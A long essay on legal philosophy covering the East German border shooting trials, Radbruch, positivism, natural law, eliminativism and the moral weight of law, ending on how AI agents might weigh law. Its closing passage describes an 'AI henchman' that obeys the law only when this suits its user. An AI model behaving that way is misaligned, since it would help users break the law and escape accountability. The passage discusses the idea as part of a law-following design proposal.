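German prosecutors count 264 people who died trying to cross the border from East to West Germany. After reunification in 1990, courts tried some of the guards who had shot them and some of the leaders behind the guards' orders. The defendants said East German law had allowed the killings. If so, it was hard to see how a court could convict them, because under the German constitution an act is punishable only if the law made it an offence before it was committed.

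Murphy treats these trials as a rare exception to his claim about judges. On his account, the Federal Court of Justice accepted in a 1992 case about two guards (BGHSt 39, 1) that it could not have upheld their convictions if valid East German law had permitted the shooting. It then held, citing Radbruch, that the border legislation was too unjust to be law. The court took a position on the grounds of law, presumably because it saw no other way to uphold the convictions.

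By 1994, at least, the same court had another way to justify convictions. It upheld those of Fritz Streletz and Heinz Kessler, two members of East Germany's National Defence Council, for two reasons. The European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001) summarises both. The first, which sounds like Radbruch, is that the section of the State Borders Act on firearms, as the regime interpreted it, flagrantly violated human rights, and nobody can rely on a justification that conflicts with higher-ranking rules. The second is that the section, correctly interpreted, did not cover these killings even at the time. On this second view the Act was law and the defendants broke it, so the court needed no moral filter. If the 1992 ruling contained a similar argument, Murphy's summary makes that ruling sound bolder than it was.

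The text of the Act gives the second argument some support. It allowed guards to shoot to prevent a serious crime, normally after a warning, and required them to preserve life where possible and to give first aid. The wording resembled West Germany's rules on the use of force. But the regime added orders to arrest or "annihilate" anyone who tried to cross, and to protect the border at all costs. Five of the seven deaths in Streletz and Kessler's trial were caused by mines, which gave no warning. In 1984 guards shot 20-year-old Michael-Horst Schmidt in the back as he climbed a ladder. Nobody gave him first aid, and he bled to death during the two hours it took to get him to a hospital. The guards were congratulated, though some regret was expressed about how much ammunition they had used.

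This statute might therefore have passed a test for gross injustice. The courts had to decide whether East German law consisted of the published text or of what the people with power actually did. Positivists can disagree about that. One who looks to enacted words can say that the killings were always crimes. Another, who thinks law depends on what officials accept in practice, will point out that East Germany never prosecuted the leaders for them. Judge Levits, in a separate opinion in the 2001 case, thought East German courts would never have read their constitution as the German courts later did.

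### How two other courts reached the same result

The Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the two leaders' convictions in 1996, together with those of another official and a former guard (BVerfGE 95, 96). It concentrated on the ban on retroactive punishment, which is normally absolute and also protects people who relied on a justification that the state later abolished. The court reasoned that the ban is this strict because citizens may trust criminal statutes enacted by a democratic legislature bound by fundamental rights. That basis for trust is missing when a state's statutes make killing a serious crime but the state treats some killings as justified and even encourages them, in grave breach of human rights. The court therefore held that the ban did not protect the defendants.

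Murphy seems to be right that this argument let the court uphold the convictions without deciding whether the excuse had been valid law. The court also approved the Federal Court of Justice's use of Radbruch and repeated that positive law must sometimes give way to justice. But a rule can "give way" because it is not law, or because it is law that a court must not apply, and the defendants go to prison in both cases.

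The court still had to show that the killings were punishable under the rest of East German law. It relied on the East German criminal code's articles on homicide and said it needed no principles above positive law for this step, so a positivist could agree with all of this reasoning.

The European Court of Human Rights could not avoid the question as easily. Streletz, Kessler and the former head of state Egon Krenz complained under Article 7 of the European Convention, which forbids convicting anyone for an act that was not an offence under national or international law when it was done. To rule on their complaint, the Court had to decide what had been an offence at the time.

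The European Court of Human Rights declined to choose between the German courts' approaches and relied mainly on East German sources. The constitution protected the dignity and liberty of the person and prohibited legal rules that contradicted it. Since 1968, Article 95 of the criminal code had barred anyone who violated human rights from pleading a statute or an order in justification. All seventeen judges concluded that the convictions did not breach Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. An inclusive positivist could argue from Article 95 that East German law contained a moral test of its own. An exclusive positivist would say that the article instructed judges to make a moral judgment. Neither would need to deny that the Borders Act was law.

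The Court's reading of these sources is stronger in some places than in others. Under East Germany's criminal code, one ground for treating an illegal crossing as serious was that people committed it together. The Court held that none of the victims' attempts was serious. But Lutz Schmidt, one of the four people for whose deaths Krenz had been convicted, was climbing the Wall with a friend when guards shot him in 1987. The Court did not explain why his attempt didn't count as serious. The duty to preserve life where possible is a better argument. Still, someone who began with no view about the justice of the shootings might have found the written law less clear than the Court did.

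*Rejecting Radbruch*, an article about the judgment, slightly overstates the case when it calls the judgment a clear rejection of Radbruch's formula. The Court said it was not its job to express an opinion on the German courts' reasoning. But it also said that the border practice could not be described as "law" within the meaning of Article 7, because it flagrantly infringed human rights and emptied the legislation of its substance. At least half of that reason is moral. Still, the Court was deciding what the word "law" covers in one treaty, and it had already said that "law" in Article 7 implies rules that people can find and whose application they can foresee. Someone could therefore accept its conclusion without having an opinion about law in general.

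Judge Zupančič thought the case would have been different if East Germany had legalised the killings by statute. He supposed it had not done so because it wanted to look respectable abroad. The Hospital Act is a statute of this kind, and parliament passed it openly and the gazette printed it. A later court trying the police who enforced it could not hold that they had ignored the written law. It would have to hold that the Act was never law, limit the ban on retroactive punishment as the Constitutional Court did, look for a crime under international law, or acquit them.

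### People who have to say what the law is

Murphy thinks the nature of law matters most to people who are not deciding a case. Suppose someone had asked a German law professor, before the trials, whether the killings were criminal homicides when they happened. She could not answer by saying how she would rule. If she thought grossly unjust East German legislation had made the killings lawful, she would be rejecting Radbruch's theory.

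Suppose she holds this view and later says she "agrees" with the Constitutional Court. She might mean that the court correctly applied the constitution as it already stood, that it used its lawful powers to change the constitution's meaning and changed it wisely, or that it exceeded its powers but did the right thing. To say whether the court applied the constitution or changed it, she has to decide whether the court's moral argument about trust was already part of the law, which positivists and their opponents dispute.

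The defendants lose either way, so it is not obvious that anyone else should care what she says. New York's marriage law in 1995 is a better example. A same-sex couple ask a lawyer whether the clerk who refused them a licence acted unlawfully. If they only want to know whether they would win in court, the lawyer needs no theory of law to try to predict what the judges will do. But if they want to know whether the state already owes them a licence, the lawyer has to choose between the moral reading and the legal sources alone, which will probably give different answers. Murphy concludes that, as far as the law is concerned, everything seems to depend on its grounds.

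The choice between positivism and nonpositivism makes less difference to what officials should do once a court has ruled. In 2006 New York's highest court ruled against same-sex couples seeking to marry. A nonpositivist can think the ruling was mistaken and still tell clerks to follow it, because Murphy notes that any plausible theory has to let officials enforce a high court's mistakes until someone overrules them. So from 2006 until the legislature acted in 2011, a positivist clerk and a nonpositivist clerk could both have had good reason to refuse the licence, while disagreeing about whether New York was following its constitution.

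Where no court will rule, people can rely only on their own view of the law. In his interview with Marshall, Murphy says that the content of law matters even more in international affairs than in domestic ones, because states mostly have to apply international law to themselves. He says the same about domestic law that applies to the highest officials, such as a president.

Imagine a treaty that forbids inhuman treatment of prisoners, and a president who asks her advisers whether it covers a new method of interrogation. One adviser is an exclusive positivist and says that the existing sources leave the question open. The other is a Dworkinian and says that the treaty, on its best interpretation, already forbids the method. A judge who heard the first adviser could fill the gap with a ruling that bound everyone. The president has no such job. She has only undertaken to keep the treaty, and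 she may be relieved to hear that it leaves her free. (An AI agent whose developer has told it to act lawfully could be in much the same position if no court will ever see what it did.)

Both advisers may think the method is cruel and tell her not to use it. Their theories lead to different advice only if she gives legal prohibitions some weight that she doesn't give to moral ones. Many people want presidents to do this, so the case is realistic. But she could ask her advisers more narrowly whether the states that signed the treaty agreed to avoid only what its words and later rulings clearly exclude, or also whatever a fair-minded person would call inhuman. That is a substantive question they can discuss without defining "law". The answer might also differ from one treaty to another, which a general theory of law would not lead her to expect.

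Dworkin's last account of law ties legal rights and duties to what courts could properly enforce, so if no court may properly review one of the president's decisions, no legal duty constrains it. This didn't trouble Dworkin, since the president would still have political duties. Murphy thinks it counts very heavily against the account. He adds that if only the label is at stake, it cannot matter much which duties we call legal, and Dworkin is moving toward eliminativism, the view that we can do without the idea of law as a separate set of norms. The label could still matter to a president who takes legal duties seriously but treats political ones as a matter of personal preference.

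### Two people who differ only about law

Despite the title of their paper, *The Practical Difference Between Natural-Law Theory and Legal Positivism*, the English legal scholars Deryck Beyleveld and Roger Brownsword deny that the two theories must lead to different conduct. They are fairly uncompromising natural lawyers themselves. They hold that valid law consists of the rules someone has a moral right to enforce. To qualify, a rule must not be immoral, officials must administer it properly, and it must come from a legitimate source.

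Beyleveld and Brownsword also answer the positivists' old complaint that natural law theory makes people either too rebellious or too submissive. They argue that the charge of rebelliousness rests on a logical mistake. Even if valid law always creates a moral obligation, it does not follow that invalid law never does. When an illegitimate regime forbids killing, people still ought not to kill. If it threatens to execute the families of men with long hair, the men probably ought to get haircuts, even though the rule is void. The charge of submissiveness assumes that natural lawyers will accept the state's word for what is law, which they of all people should not do.

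A natural lawyer can also deal with excuses in the ordinary way. Suppose a man on trial for war crimes pleads that his orders were lawful and that his superiors would have killed him if he had refused. The natural lawyer will reject the first plea if the orders were wicked, but he may accept the second as a full defence, or at least as a reason for a lighter sentence.

Beyleveld and Brownsword imagine two people who share the same ethics and beliefs about human nature, and differ only in their concept of law. They conclude that these two would necessarily favour the same institutions and rules. They allow that positivism is compatible with arrangements that a natural lawyer could not defend, but a positivist is free to reject those arrangements too. They remain agnostic about whether either theory tends to make people more submissive or more critical until somebody can explain how ideas about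 law affect what people do.

They think the important disagreement is theoretical. A positivist thinks all the rules that powerful people present as law are one kind of social fact, whereas a natural lawyer thinks there may be two kinds. Their analogy is with fines and compensation. A court orders someone to hand over money in both cases, but it would be a mistake to call them basically the same thing.

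Their thought experiment seems to have an obvious counterexample. Suppose the positivist and the natural lawyer both believe that nobody should be punished for doing what the law allowed at the time. After the regime falls, a court tries a policeman who arrested a doctor under the Hospital Act. The positivist says the policeman should go free because the Act was law, while the natural lawyer says the court may convict him because it never was. They appear to have the same ethics but disagree about whether to imprison him.

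But they share only the wording of their principle. If they say in more detail when they think punishment is unfair, they may find that they agree about the policeman, and one of them will have to reword the principle. If they still disagree, their disagreement is about punishment, and they could have had it without discussing the nature of law. So the counterexample fails, but it suggests how a theory of law can make a practical difference when people adopt a rule containing the word "law" and apply it as worded. Private citizens can reword their principles when they notice this, but a judge often can't, because the rule comes from a constitution or a treaty.

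### Rules that refer to earlier law

Several legal consequences can depend on whether something was already law. In most of them one could ask a more specific question instead.

| Issue | Where earlier law comes in | A question without the word |
|---|---|---|
| Retroactive punishment | A court may convict only if the act was already an offence | Did the defendant have fair warning that he could be punished? |
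| Lawful authority | An official has a defence if the law authorised what he did | Did a recognised body authorise it, and should that excuse him? |
| Superior orders | In East Germany, soldiers had a defence unless an order manifestly broke international law or a criminal statute | How obvious was it that the order was wrong? |
| Mistake about the law | The American Model Penal Code excuses reasonable reliance on certain official interpretations | Who told him he could do it, and was it reasonable to believe them? |
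| Milder penalty | A court applies the later penalty if it is lighter than the earlier one | What sentence did the earlier code prescribe? |
| Claims about the past | A surviving partner seeks a pension because the state wrongly refused to let the couple marry | Should the state make up for having refused them? |

The middle rows are straightforward. A defence based on mistake or on orders already concerns what someone could reasonably have believed. Judge Zupančič pointed out that the East German leaders were badly placed to use such a defence, since they had helped to create the official interpretation they claimed to rely on. The German courts chose the leaders' penalties by comparing two published criminal codes and applying West German law because it was milder.

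The replacement question is harder to answer than the original in cases of retroactive punishment. When the leaders said that they could not have foreseen their convictions, the European Court of Human Rights replied that they had largely created the gap between East Germany's legislation and its practice. That reply is convincing against a minister but much less so against a guard. In *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), decided the same day, the Court also found no violation in the case of a former guard, but a judge who asked only about fair warning might well have hesitated longer over his case.

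There is also a reason not to make the replacement. The ban on retroactive punishment exists partly to stop courts from convicting people because they seem to deserve it, and a court that asks what warning was fair has more freedom than one that asks what the statute said. This supports tying the ban to published enactments, but it doesn't support positivism, because a nonpositivist can want criminal courts to follow texts strictly for the same moral reason.

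The pension claim is the one case that is hard to treat as a merely verbal dispute. A legislature could settle it by voting to compensate everyone whom the state had refused to marry, without agreeing on what the law was in 1995. But a court without such a statute has to decide whether the couple already had a right that the state violated. The positivist and the nonpositivist could agree that the refusal was unjust and still disagree about whether the couple had that right. They could stop saying "law" and ask what New York's constitution, properly read, required in 1995, but they would still disagree about whether reading it properly takes moral judgment. As a result, one of them will award the pension while the other may not.

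## Can we drop the word and ask directly how much legal facts matter?

A court deciding the pension claim may have to ask what the law was in 1995. Most people don't have to ask what the law is, and some legal philosophers think they should stop. They could ask instead what officials are likely to do, and what people ought to do given what officials have already done. This view is called eliminativism about law. Eliminativists accept that parliaments pass statutes and that judges send people to prison, but they want to stop arguing about which of the resulting rules are really law.

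Two terms make it easier to leave that question open. A legal fact is the fact that a legal institution has enacted, ruled or practised something, whether or not the result should be called "law". Its moral weight is how strongly it counts morally for or against an action. For example, it is a legal fact that parliament passed the Hospital Act. A positivist and a filter theorist can both ask how much this fact should matter to the doctor with the patient in front of her.

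### The case for giving up the question

Lewis Kornhauser's version, in "Doing Without the Concept of Law" (2015), is about how people make decisions. As Nye reports his argument, the usual picture is that a person first works out what the law requires and then considers whether other reasons outweigh it. Kornhauser thinks she needs only one step, in which she weighs all her reasons together. Statutes and judgments still matter, because people use them to coordinate what they do, but she can consult them much as she would a railway timetable, which is useful because other people act on it.

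Scott Hershovitz, an American legal philosopher, reaches a similar position in "The End of Jurisprudence" (2015) by denying that there is a special, legal kind of obligation. He compares law with promises, chess and the rules of rental houses. A list of rules on the fridge of a rental house may change what guests owe the owner, but nobody thinks it creates a separate kind of obligation for philosophers to investigate. Hershovitz thinks the same is true of statutes, and that philosophers should study how statutes change what people morally owe each other.

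The chess example supports Hershovitz's view less than the rental house example does, because there are facts about what the rules of chess require even when nobody has any reason to finish the game. He can reply that these facts are not obligations of any kind, but people can still ask what the rules require.

Nye thinks the debate has reached a permanent impasse, because each side can redescribe any evidence to fit its own theory. The California Civil Code, for example, makes a contract unlawful if it is "contrary to good morals". Inclusive and exclusive positivists disagree about this clause just as they do about a constitutional ban on violating human dignity, and a nonpositivist takes it as one more sign that law and morality are intertwined. They all agree about the clause's wording, the vote that enacted it and what judges should do. If a judge says the law obliges him to strike down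 an immoral contract, the exclusive positivist can reply that he is really making new law.

She compares this to an argument about whether ice cream can ever be a meal. If one person says she had ice cream for lunch yesterday, the other can answer that she skipped lunch and had a treat. Physicists have argued about string theory for decades without agreeing, but they look for experiments that might rule it out. Nye sees nothing that could rule out a position in legal philosophy in the same way.

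People disagree about morality at least as stubbornly, and they rely on intuitions there too. Nye replies that moral questions have real stakes, and that moral intuitions are at least the right kind of evidence because they come from experience of suffering. Her argument then depends less on the impasse than on her claim that nothing is at stake in what the law is. She thinks people could manage even if the two theories disagreed about every legal question. That is too strong as long as constitutions and treaties contain rules that refer to earlier law, such as the ban on retroactive punishment.

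She is more convincing about everyday questions. Someone who asks whether it is legal to possess marijuana in Colorado may want to know whether the police will arrest him, how the Supreme Court will deal with the conflict between state and federal statutes, or how it should. Once he says which of these he means, he doesn't need a theory of law to look for the answer.

### Legal duties as moral duties

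Mark Greenberg comes close to this position while continuing to talk about law. On his moral impact theory, legal obligations are the moral obligations that exist because of what legal institutions have done. In *The Moral Impact Theory, the Dependence View, and Natural Law* (2017), he explains how an institution can create them. To fill in his example, suppose a town needs protection from floods. Everyone has a general duty to help, but there are several possible schemes, and each will work only if most people contribute to it. Nobody yet has a duty to contribute to any particular one.

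The legislature then chooses a scheme, sets up an office to run it and penalises people who don't pay. Most people will now probably contribute, so a contribution to this scheme will do some good, and it would be unfair to leave the cost to others. If the legislature is democratic, people have another reason to accept its choice. Together these reasons may turn the general duty to help into a duty to pay for this scheme. On the moral impact theory, that moral duty is the legal duty.

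Many lawyers and philosophers understand legal obligations differently, as what Greenberg calls paper obligations. A sociologist who reports that Jews have an obligation not to eat meat with milk is describing what a group recognises in its practices as obligatory, and she can do so without taking a view on whether they should avoid it. Most people who say that Americans have a legal obligation to file their tax returns by 15 April mean something similar. Greenberg holds that a paper obligation is not a kind of obligation.

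Greenberg accepts the surprising consequence that a misreading of a statute can change what the law requires. Suppose the text of the flood statute clearly describes scheme A, but a large company misreads it early on and most people end up following a slightly different scheme B. Respect for the legislature may favour A, while fairness and the need to stop the floods may favour B. If people ought on balance to take part in B, then on his view the law requires B. Most lawyers would surely say that the company got the law wrong and that everyone copied its mistake. Greenberg replies that we already call what the text describes its linguistic meaning, and that calling it an "obligation" as well makes nothing clearer.

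Some moral obligations that result from a statute can't be legal ones. People have a strong moral reason to smuggle patients over the border only because parliament passed the Hospital Act. Greenberg excludes such cases by requiring that an obligation come about in "the legally proper way". He thinks the point of law is to improve the moral situation, so an obligation to repair damage an institution has done doesn't qualify. Nor does an obligation that is too remote, such as the obligation to keep a promise to help a friend with her tax return.

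Nye objects that not everybody shares this idea of what law is for, and that it would be simpler to stop sorting obligations into legal and non-legal ones. Someone who already knows her obligations and how each came about learns nothing more about how to act when Greenberg tells her which are legal. Greenberg's theory therefore leads towards eliminativism, though he doesn't fully adopt it.

Greenberg still disagrees with positivists about why a statute has the effect it has, even if he and a follower of Hart would both read every statute as judges customarily do. He thinks the custom matters only for moral reasons, so it would stop mattering in this way if those reasons changed.

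Dworkin's late view leads to a similar conclusion. If legal rights are simply the political rights that courts should enforce on demand, a judge who knows what she should enforce doesn't also need to find out what the law is. Greenberg finds Dworkin's argument for this view extremely weak. Dworkin claimed that if law and morality were separate systems, we would have to look to one of them to learn how they were related, and either way we would be arguing in a circle. Greenberg replies that neither legal nor moral norms would answer that question, because it is about what makes legal claims true, not what anybody ought to do. He adds that Dworkin then simply starts from the premise that law is part of political morality, which is what positivists deny.

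He also thinks Dworkin's definition gets an explanation backwards. Courts shouldn't enforce the moral duty not to lie, and an obvious reason is that it isn't usually a legal duty. But if "legal" just means "such that courts should enforce it", this amounts to saying that courts shouldn't enforce the duty because they shouldn't enforce it. Dworkin could instead say that no legal institution created the duty. That is a good explanation, but it relies on a legal fact and doesn't use the idea of law.

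### What would people lose?

Liam Murphy thinks these theories leave out the idea of law as a normative order distinct from morality. People want to say that a precedent is law but courts should overrule it, or that a statute is valid but judges should strike it down. Someone who thinks legal duties are a kind of moral duty cannot easily say this, because if she decides that a duty is legal, she has already decided that it morally binds her.

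Nye answers that an eliminativist can make the same criticism in other words, by saying that a judge should depart from the usual practice of enforcing statutes because this one is wicked. Nye and Kornhauser respond similarly to Murphy's example of a Singapore statute that made sex between men a crime, although the government had said it would not actively enforce it. Murphy thought gay men had a complaint that a prediction about prosecutions would leave out. Nye and Kornhauser agree that they had a complaint, but say it was about the legislature publicly condemning them, whether or not one calls the result law.

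This seems right about Singapore, because a legal fact is enough to explain the insult. But Nye also says that a question about what the law is, unless it is metaphysical, must be either predictive or moral, and that list is incomplete. An accountant may want to know how much tax a code requires on an inheritance even if she thinks that the tax office will never notice and that the tax is unjust. She is asking about a paper obligation. Nye can allow for this question, since she lets people stipulate that by "law" they mean norms with the right source and then discuss those norms. But those norms are then an order distinct from morality, so Murphy keeps most of what he wanted, though not the claim that this order is the law.

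Greenberg mentions a variant of his theory that might also meet Murphy's objection. On this version, legal obligations are the moral obligations that an institution's actions would have created if the government had been fully legitimate. A person could then have a legal obligation under a dictatorship without having any actual moral obligation. This restores some separation between law and morality, but only by giving up the idea that legal obligations are always real obligations.

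Hershovitz returned to the subject in his book *Law Is a Moral Practice* (2023). Watson, in *In What Sense Is Law a Moral Practice?* (2024), complains that the title can mean several things. Few would dispute that statutes and judgments often change what people owe each other. The claim that all legal rights and duties are moral ones is much more surprising, and Watson thinks Hershovitz slides between the two claims. He imagines a lawyer, late for court, who reaches a stop sign on an empty plain where she can see for miles. She thinks the law requires her to stop and wonders whether she should. If law is part of morality, she seems to have already answered her question. A defender can reply that her legal duty is a moral duty that other duties can outweigh, or that "stop at stop signs" is only a rule of thumb for finding out what the law requires.

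Hershovitz argues mainly from what lawyers do in court. They make claims about who owes what to whom, and they want the judge to act on them, often by interfering seriously with somebody's life. He says these must be moral claims, since he uses "moral" for all genuine rights and duties. Watson agrees that judges face moral decisions but points out that the lawyers may first be arguing about rights that depend only on a text or custom, and that these rights then affect what the judge should do. Most lawyers think they distinguish law from morality. Hershovitz replies that they think this because their idea of morality is too simple and they overlook how much an institution can change people's rights.

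He also worries that lawyers who treat law as a separate system will stop thinking that morality constrains them. Watson thinks one could remind them that it does. Watson's other objection is harder to answer. Moral impact theorists say that a statute affects what people owe each other by coordinating their behaviour and creating expectations. But people must coordinate around something, and Watson thinks they coordinate around norms whose content depends only on their source. The theory would then presuppose the norms that its proponents decline to explain.

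The flood scheme suggests a partial reply. The people who follow scheme B are coordinating around a company's mistake and only need to know what their neighbours are likely to do. In most cases, though, they expect their neighbours to do roughly what the statute describes, so they need to know what it describes. Hershovitz can call this the meaning of a text and Watson can call it a norm, but it is not clear that they then disagree. Hershovitz himself says that people use "law" for at least eight different sets of norms and that positivism is true of some of them. Watson is right that this is hard to reconcile with Hershovitz's claim that "the law" is a mythical entity.

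### What kind of weight?

People who stop asking what the law is and instead ask how much an enactment should matter may still disagree about what kind of reason it gives them. The simplest view is that an enactment gives people one reason among others. Someone who has benefited from other people's obedience might think she owes them some obedience in return. She then has a reason to comply with every enactment, even a pointless one, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason.

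Raz thought that a rule with authority does more than this. He thought it gives people a "protected reason", which is a reason to do something combined with a reason not to act on certain considerations against it. Suppose the arbiter whom the two farmers asked to divide their water gives one of them a reason of strength 3 to leave the stream alone, while his greater need gives him a reason of strength 5 to use it. If these reasons simply competed, he would take the water. But he agreed to let the arbiter judge whose need was greater, so he should disregard that need and leave the stream alone. If his neighbour's barn catches fire, he may take the water after all, because he never agreed to disregard fires. To describe how much the arbiter's decision matters, we therefore need a list of the reasons it excludes as well as a number for its strength.

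Another possibility is that an enactment gives people no reason in itself and matters only through its effects. Greenberg takes a similar view of most modern legal systems in *How to Explain Things with Force* (2016). He agrees with what he calls a widespread consensus that there is no general moral obligation to obey even elected representatives. On this view, an enactment changes people's obligations by changing their circumstances, as it did in the town with the floods. The same statute might create a serious duty in one town and none in another where nobody has heard of it.

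Democracy doesn't fit this description perfectly. Greenberg thinks that when people can take part in government as equals, they have some reason to comply with the resulting decisions. He compares such a decision to an agreement, which can bind people even if a different agreement would have been much fairer. That reason comes from how people made the decision, not from its later effects. He avoids contradiction by adding that the reason is not always strong enough to create an obligation. But on his view too, a democratic enactment gives people some reason to comply before anybody has acted on it.

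How much legal facts matter also depends on who is deciding. Nye reports that Murphy thinks private individuals have at most a weak obligation to obey the law, while states and their officials often have a strong one. This is plausible even for an ordinary speed limit. A driver with a sick child in the back does little harm by speeding on an empty road at night. The judge who hears the case has more reason to follow the statute, and may have good reason to fine the driver even if she would have sped too. Other drivers have relied on courts to enforce the limit, and if she replaced it with one of her own, she would be taking a decision away from the legislature.

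A state that has signed a treaty is in a different position again. Other states may have given something up in return for its signature, and often no court can make it comply, so they depend heavily on its willingness to. If a powerful state ignores a treaty, it may destroy the whole arrangement, whereas legal institutions usually survive when a citizen ignores a statute.

Kornhauser and Nye can accept all of this. In their view, an official's obligations depend on the statutes and rulings together with whatever else is morally relevant, including her role. Nye adds that even a junior clerk who just follows instructions has made a moral choice, because he has decided that other reasons hardly ever outweigh obedience. So when we ask how much the Hospital Act matters, we have to say for whom. The doctor, the judge and the clerk who orders the hospital's forms could each give a different answer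 without disagreeing about law or morality.

### Do people care that something is law?

In *The Force of Law*, Schauer doubts that people often obey the law just because it is the law. He argues that other philosophers have overestimated such obedience because they assume that anyone who complies with a law against her own interest does so out of respect for law. But most people who refrain from theft and assault do so because they think these things are wrong, and they would refrain even if no statute forbade them. To find real obedience, we should look at cases where the law requires something that people would otherwise think wrong or pointless, and where nobody will punish them for ignoring it.

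According to Greenberg, Schauer found few studies of such cases, and those suggest that people tend to follow their own judgment. Schauer also cites rates of non-compliance above 50% for several rules that authorities seldom enforce, including rules about jury service, pet licences, car-pool lanes, appearing in court for traffic violations, paying fares where nobody checks tickets, and paying tax on income that nobody has reported. He concludes that coercion is probably the main way law affects behaviour. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to obey if they think the authorities are legitimate, but Schauer objects that Tyler mostly asked about rules that people already thought were good.

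Greenberg replies that Schauer has overlooked how an enactment can create moral reasons. The people in the flooded town may pay because it would be unfair not to, without caring that the scheme is law. But they would not be paying for this scheme if the legislature had not chosen it. Schauer says he would abstain from insider trading and shoplifting even if they were legal. Greenberg answers that legal rules have already shaped what counts as a share in a company and who owns the goods in the shop. He makes the same point about Tyler's examples. People who think parking rules are sensible would hardly park in exactly the same places and for the same length of time if there were no rules and they consulted only their consciences.

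Even punishment can work partly by giving people moral reasons to comply. If the legislature fines those who don't pay for the flood scheme, more people will pay, which makes it more unfair for anyone else not to. People may also have sensible grounds for a general policy of obeying the law, such as doubts about their own judgment or a lack of time to think about every rule. Someone with such a policy can stop at the sign on the empty plain without having a mysterious reverence for law.

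Greenberg's reply shows that coercion need not be the main remaining reason for compliance once we set aside obedience to law as such. It doesn't show that such obedience is common, and he doesn't claim that it is. But he points out that the compliance figures are consistent with a substantial number of people obeying because the law requires it. If 55% of passengers travel without a ticket where nobody checks, 45% still pay, and we can't tell why from the figures.

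These are facts about what moves people, whereas the moral weight of an enactment is about what should move them. People may have a duty to answer a jury summons even if most of them ignore it. But on Greenberg's account, what people do can affect what they ought to do. It is unfair to avoid a fare that nearly everyone else pays, but much less clearly unfair if most passengers don't pay. So where a rule's weight comes mainly from coordination and fairness, widespread disobedience can reduce that weight, and Schauer's figures then bear on what people ought to do.

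### A translation with numbers

We can now test whether a positivist and a filter theorist could stop arguing about law and compare weights instead. Suppose they agree on how to grade the injustice of any enactment from 0 to 10. The positivist calls every enactment law. She gives it a weight of 10 if its injustice is below 8, and no weight otherwise. The filter theorist calls an enactment law only if its injustice is below 8, and gives every law a weight of 10. Each thinks people should comply if this weight exceeds that of the reasons against complying. Suppose those reasons weigh 4.

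| Injustice of the enactment | Positivist | Filter theorist | Reasons against | What both recommend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | Law, weight 10 | Law, weight 10 | 4 | Comply, since 10 is more than 4 |
| Level 9 | Law, weight 0 | Not law, so weight 0 | 4 | Do not comply, since 0 is less than 4 |

Their agreement doesn't depend on these particular levels or on the opposing reasons weighing 4. If *w* is an enactment's weight and *i* its level of injustice, both accept that *w* = 10 when *i* is less than 8, and *w* = 0 otherwise. The positivist explains the zero weight by saying that some laws have no weight, and the filter theorist by saying that some enactments aren't laws. They will therefore recommend the same action whenever people only need to decide whether to comply, even if they still disagree about whether the level 9 enactment is law.

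The numbers show only that whatever a filter theorist thinks people should do, a positivist can consistently think so too. A particular positivist and a particular filter theorist may still disagree. A positivist who gave all enactments a weight of 10 would comply at level 9, because 10 is more than 4. She would disagree with the first positivist just as much as with the filter theorist, and she could argue with either of them without mentioning law. The same applies if two people grade the Hospital Act differently, or if one thinks an enactment loses its weight gradually rather than all at once at level 8.

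### Where the translation fails

An enactment with no weight as law often has weight for other reasons, though the simple version assumes it has none. Suppose openly defying the level 9 enactment would set off riots, which gives people a reason of strength 3 to comply. They should still defy it if the opposing reasons weigh 4, but comply if those reasons weigh only 2. Anyone who reasons from "it isn't law" to "it has no weight" will get the second case wrong. Aquinas already made an exception for unjust laws when disobedience would cause disorder.

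The filter theorist and the positivist can easily restore their agreement. The filter theorist can say that the enactment isn't law but that the danger of riots gives people a reason of strength 3, and the positivist can say that it is a law with a weight of 3. This solution is harder for the filter theorist to accept if the remaining reason comes from the legislature's authority and not from the danger of riots, which was Dworkin's view of the Fugitive Slave Acts. A filter theorist who agrees with Dworkin has to explain why an enactment that carries some of its maker's authority isn't law. If he denies that it carries any, he and Dworkin disagree about how far a legislature's authority extends, which is a moral question.

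The moral reading causes more trouble, because it changes what the law requires. In the flood statute example, suppose respect for the legislature's decision gives people a reason of strength 4 to follow scheme A, while fairness and the need to prevent floods give them a reason of strength 7 to follow scheme B. A positivist may say that the law requires A. If she also gives every tolerable law a flat weight of 10, she will recommend A, because 10 is more than 7. Greenberg will say that the law requires B and will recommend it. Both think that people should obey this law, but they tell people to do different things.

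They can agree only if she stops giving the law a flat weight and counts the underlying reasons separately, as Greenberg does. She will then recommend B but say that people should not follow the law here, while he says that they should. So we have to ask both how much weight an enactment has and what it is a reason to do, and we may not be able to answer the second question from the text alone.

A similar problem arises when the sources leave a question open. Suppose a same-sex couple applies to a New York clerk for a marriage licence in 1995. His office has always refused such applications, and the need to follow its practice gives him a reason of strength 4 to refuse. Equality is a reason to grant the licence, and he thinks an official should give a moral principle a weight of 10 if it is part of the law, but only 3 if it is merely his own conviction. A Dworkinian will tell him that equality,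 properly understood, already entitles the couple to a licence under the state constitution, so he should grant it, because 10 is more than 4. A positivist will tell him that the law doesn't settle the question, so he should refuse, because 3 is less than 4. The two advisers agree about every legal fact and about the importance of equality, but they give opposite advice.

An eliminativist would ask the clerk where the extra 7 comes from. Perhaps officials should defer to principles that the people have adopted, or to expectations that couples have formed. The advisers can then ask whether New Yorkers had adopted this principle, and whether anyone relied on it, without asking whether it was law. A Dworkinian would probably say instead that the state had already relied on the same principle of equality when it dealt with other citizens, and that it owes this couple the same treatment. A positivist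 can accept that argument and add the 7 without changing her mind about what the law was. If she rejects it, she and the Dworkinian have a moral disagreement about how much consistency with its past decisions a state owes people, and she could have the same disagreement with another positivist.

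## How do AI developers and researchers now decide the weight of law?

The New York clerk could weigh equality against his office's practice when a couple came to his counter, but a company that builds an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) has to settle much of this in advance. It must decide whether the agent should refuse every illegal request or only those involving serious offences, and what the agent should do if the law itself is wicked. AI companies and legal scholars have been writing down answers for a few years, and they generally say more about how much law should count than about what law is.

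### Law above instructions

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) make the fullest proposal in *Law-Following AI*. They contrast two kinds of AI agent that are loyal to their users. The first, which they call an AI henchman, obeys the law only when this suits its user, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit so that the police have no reason to search his car. The second, a law-following agent, refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The law already limits human agents in this way. An employee has to obey her employer's instructions only if they are lawful, and she can't escape liability by saying she followed orders.

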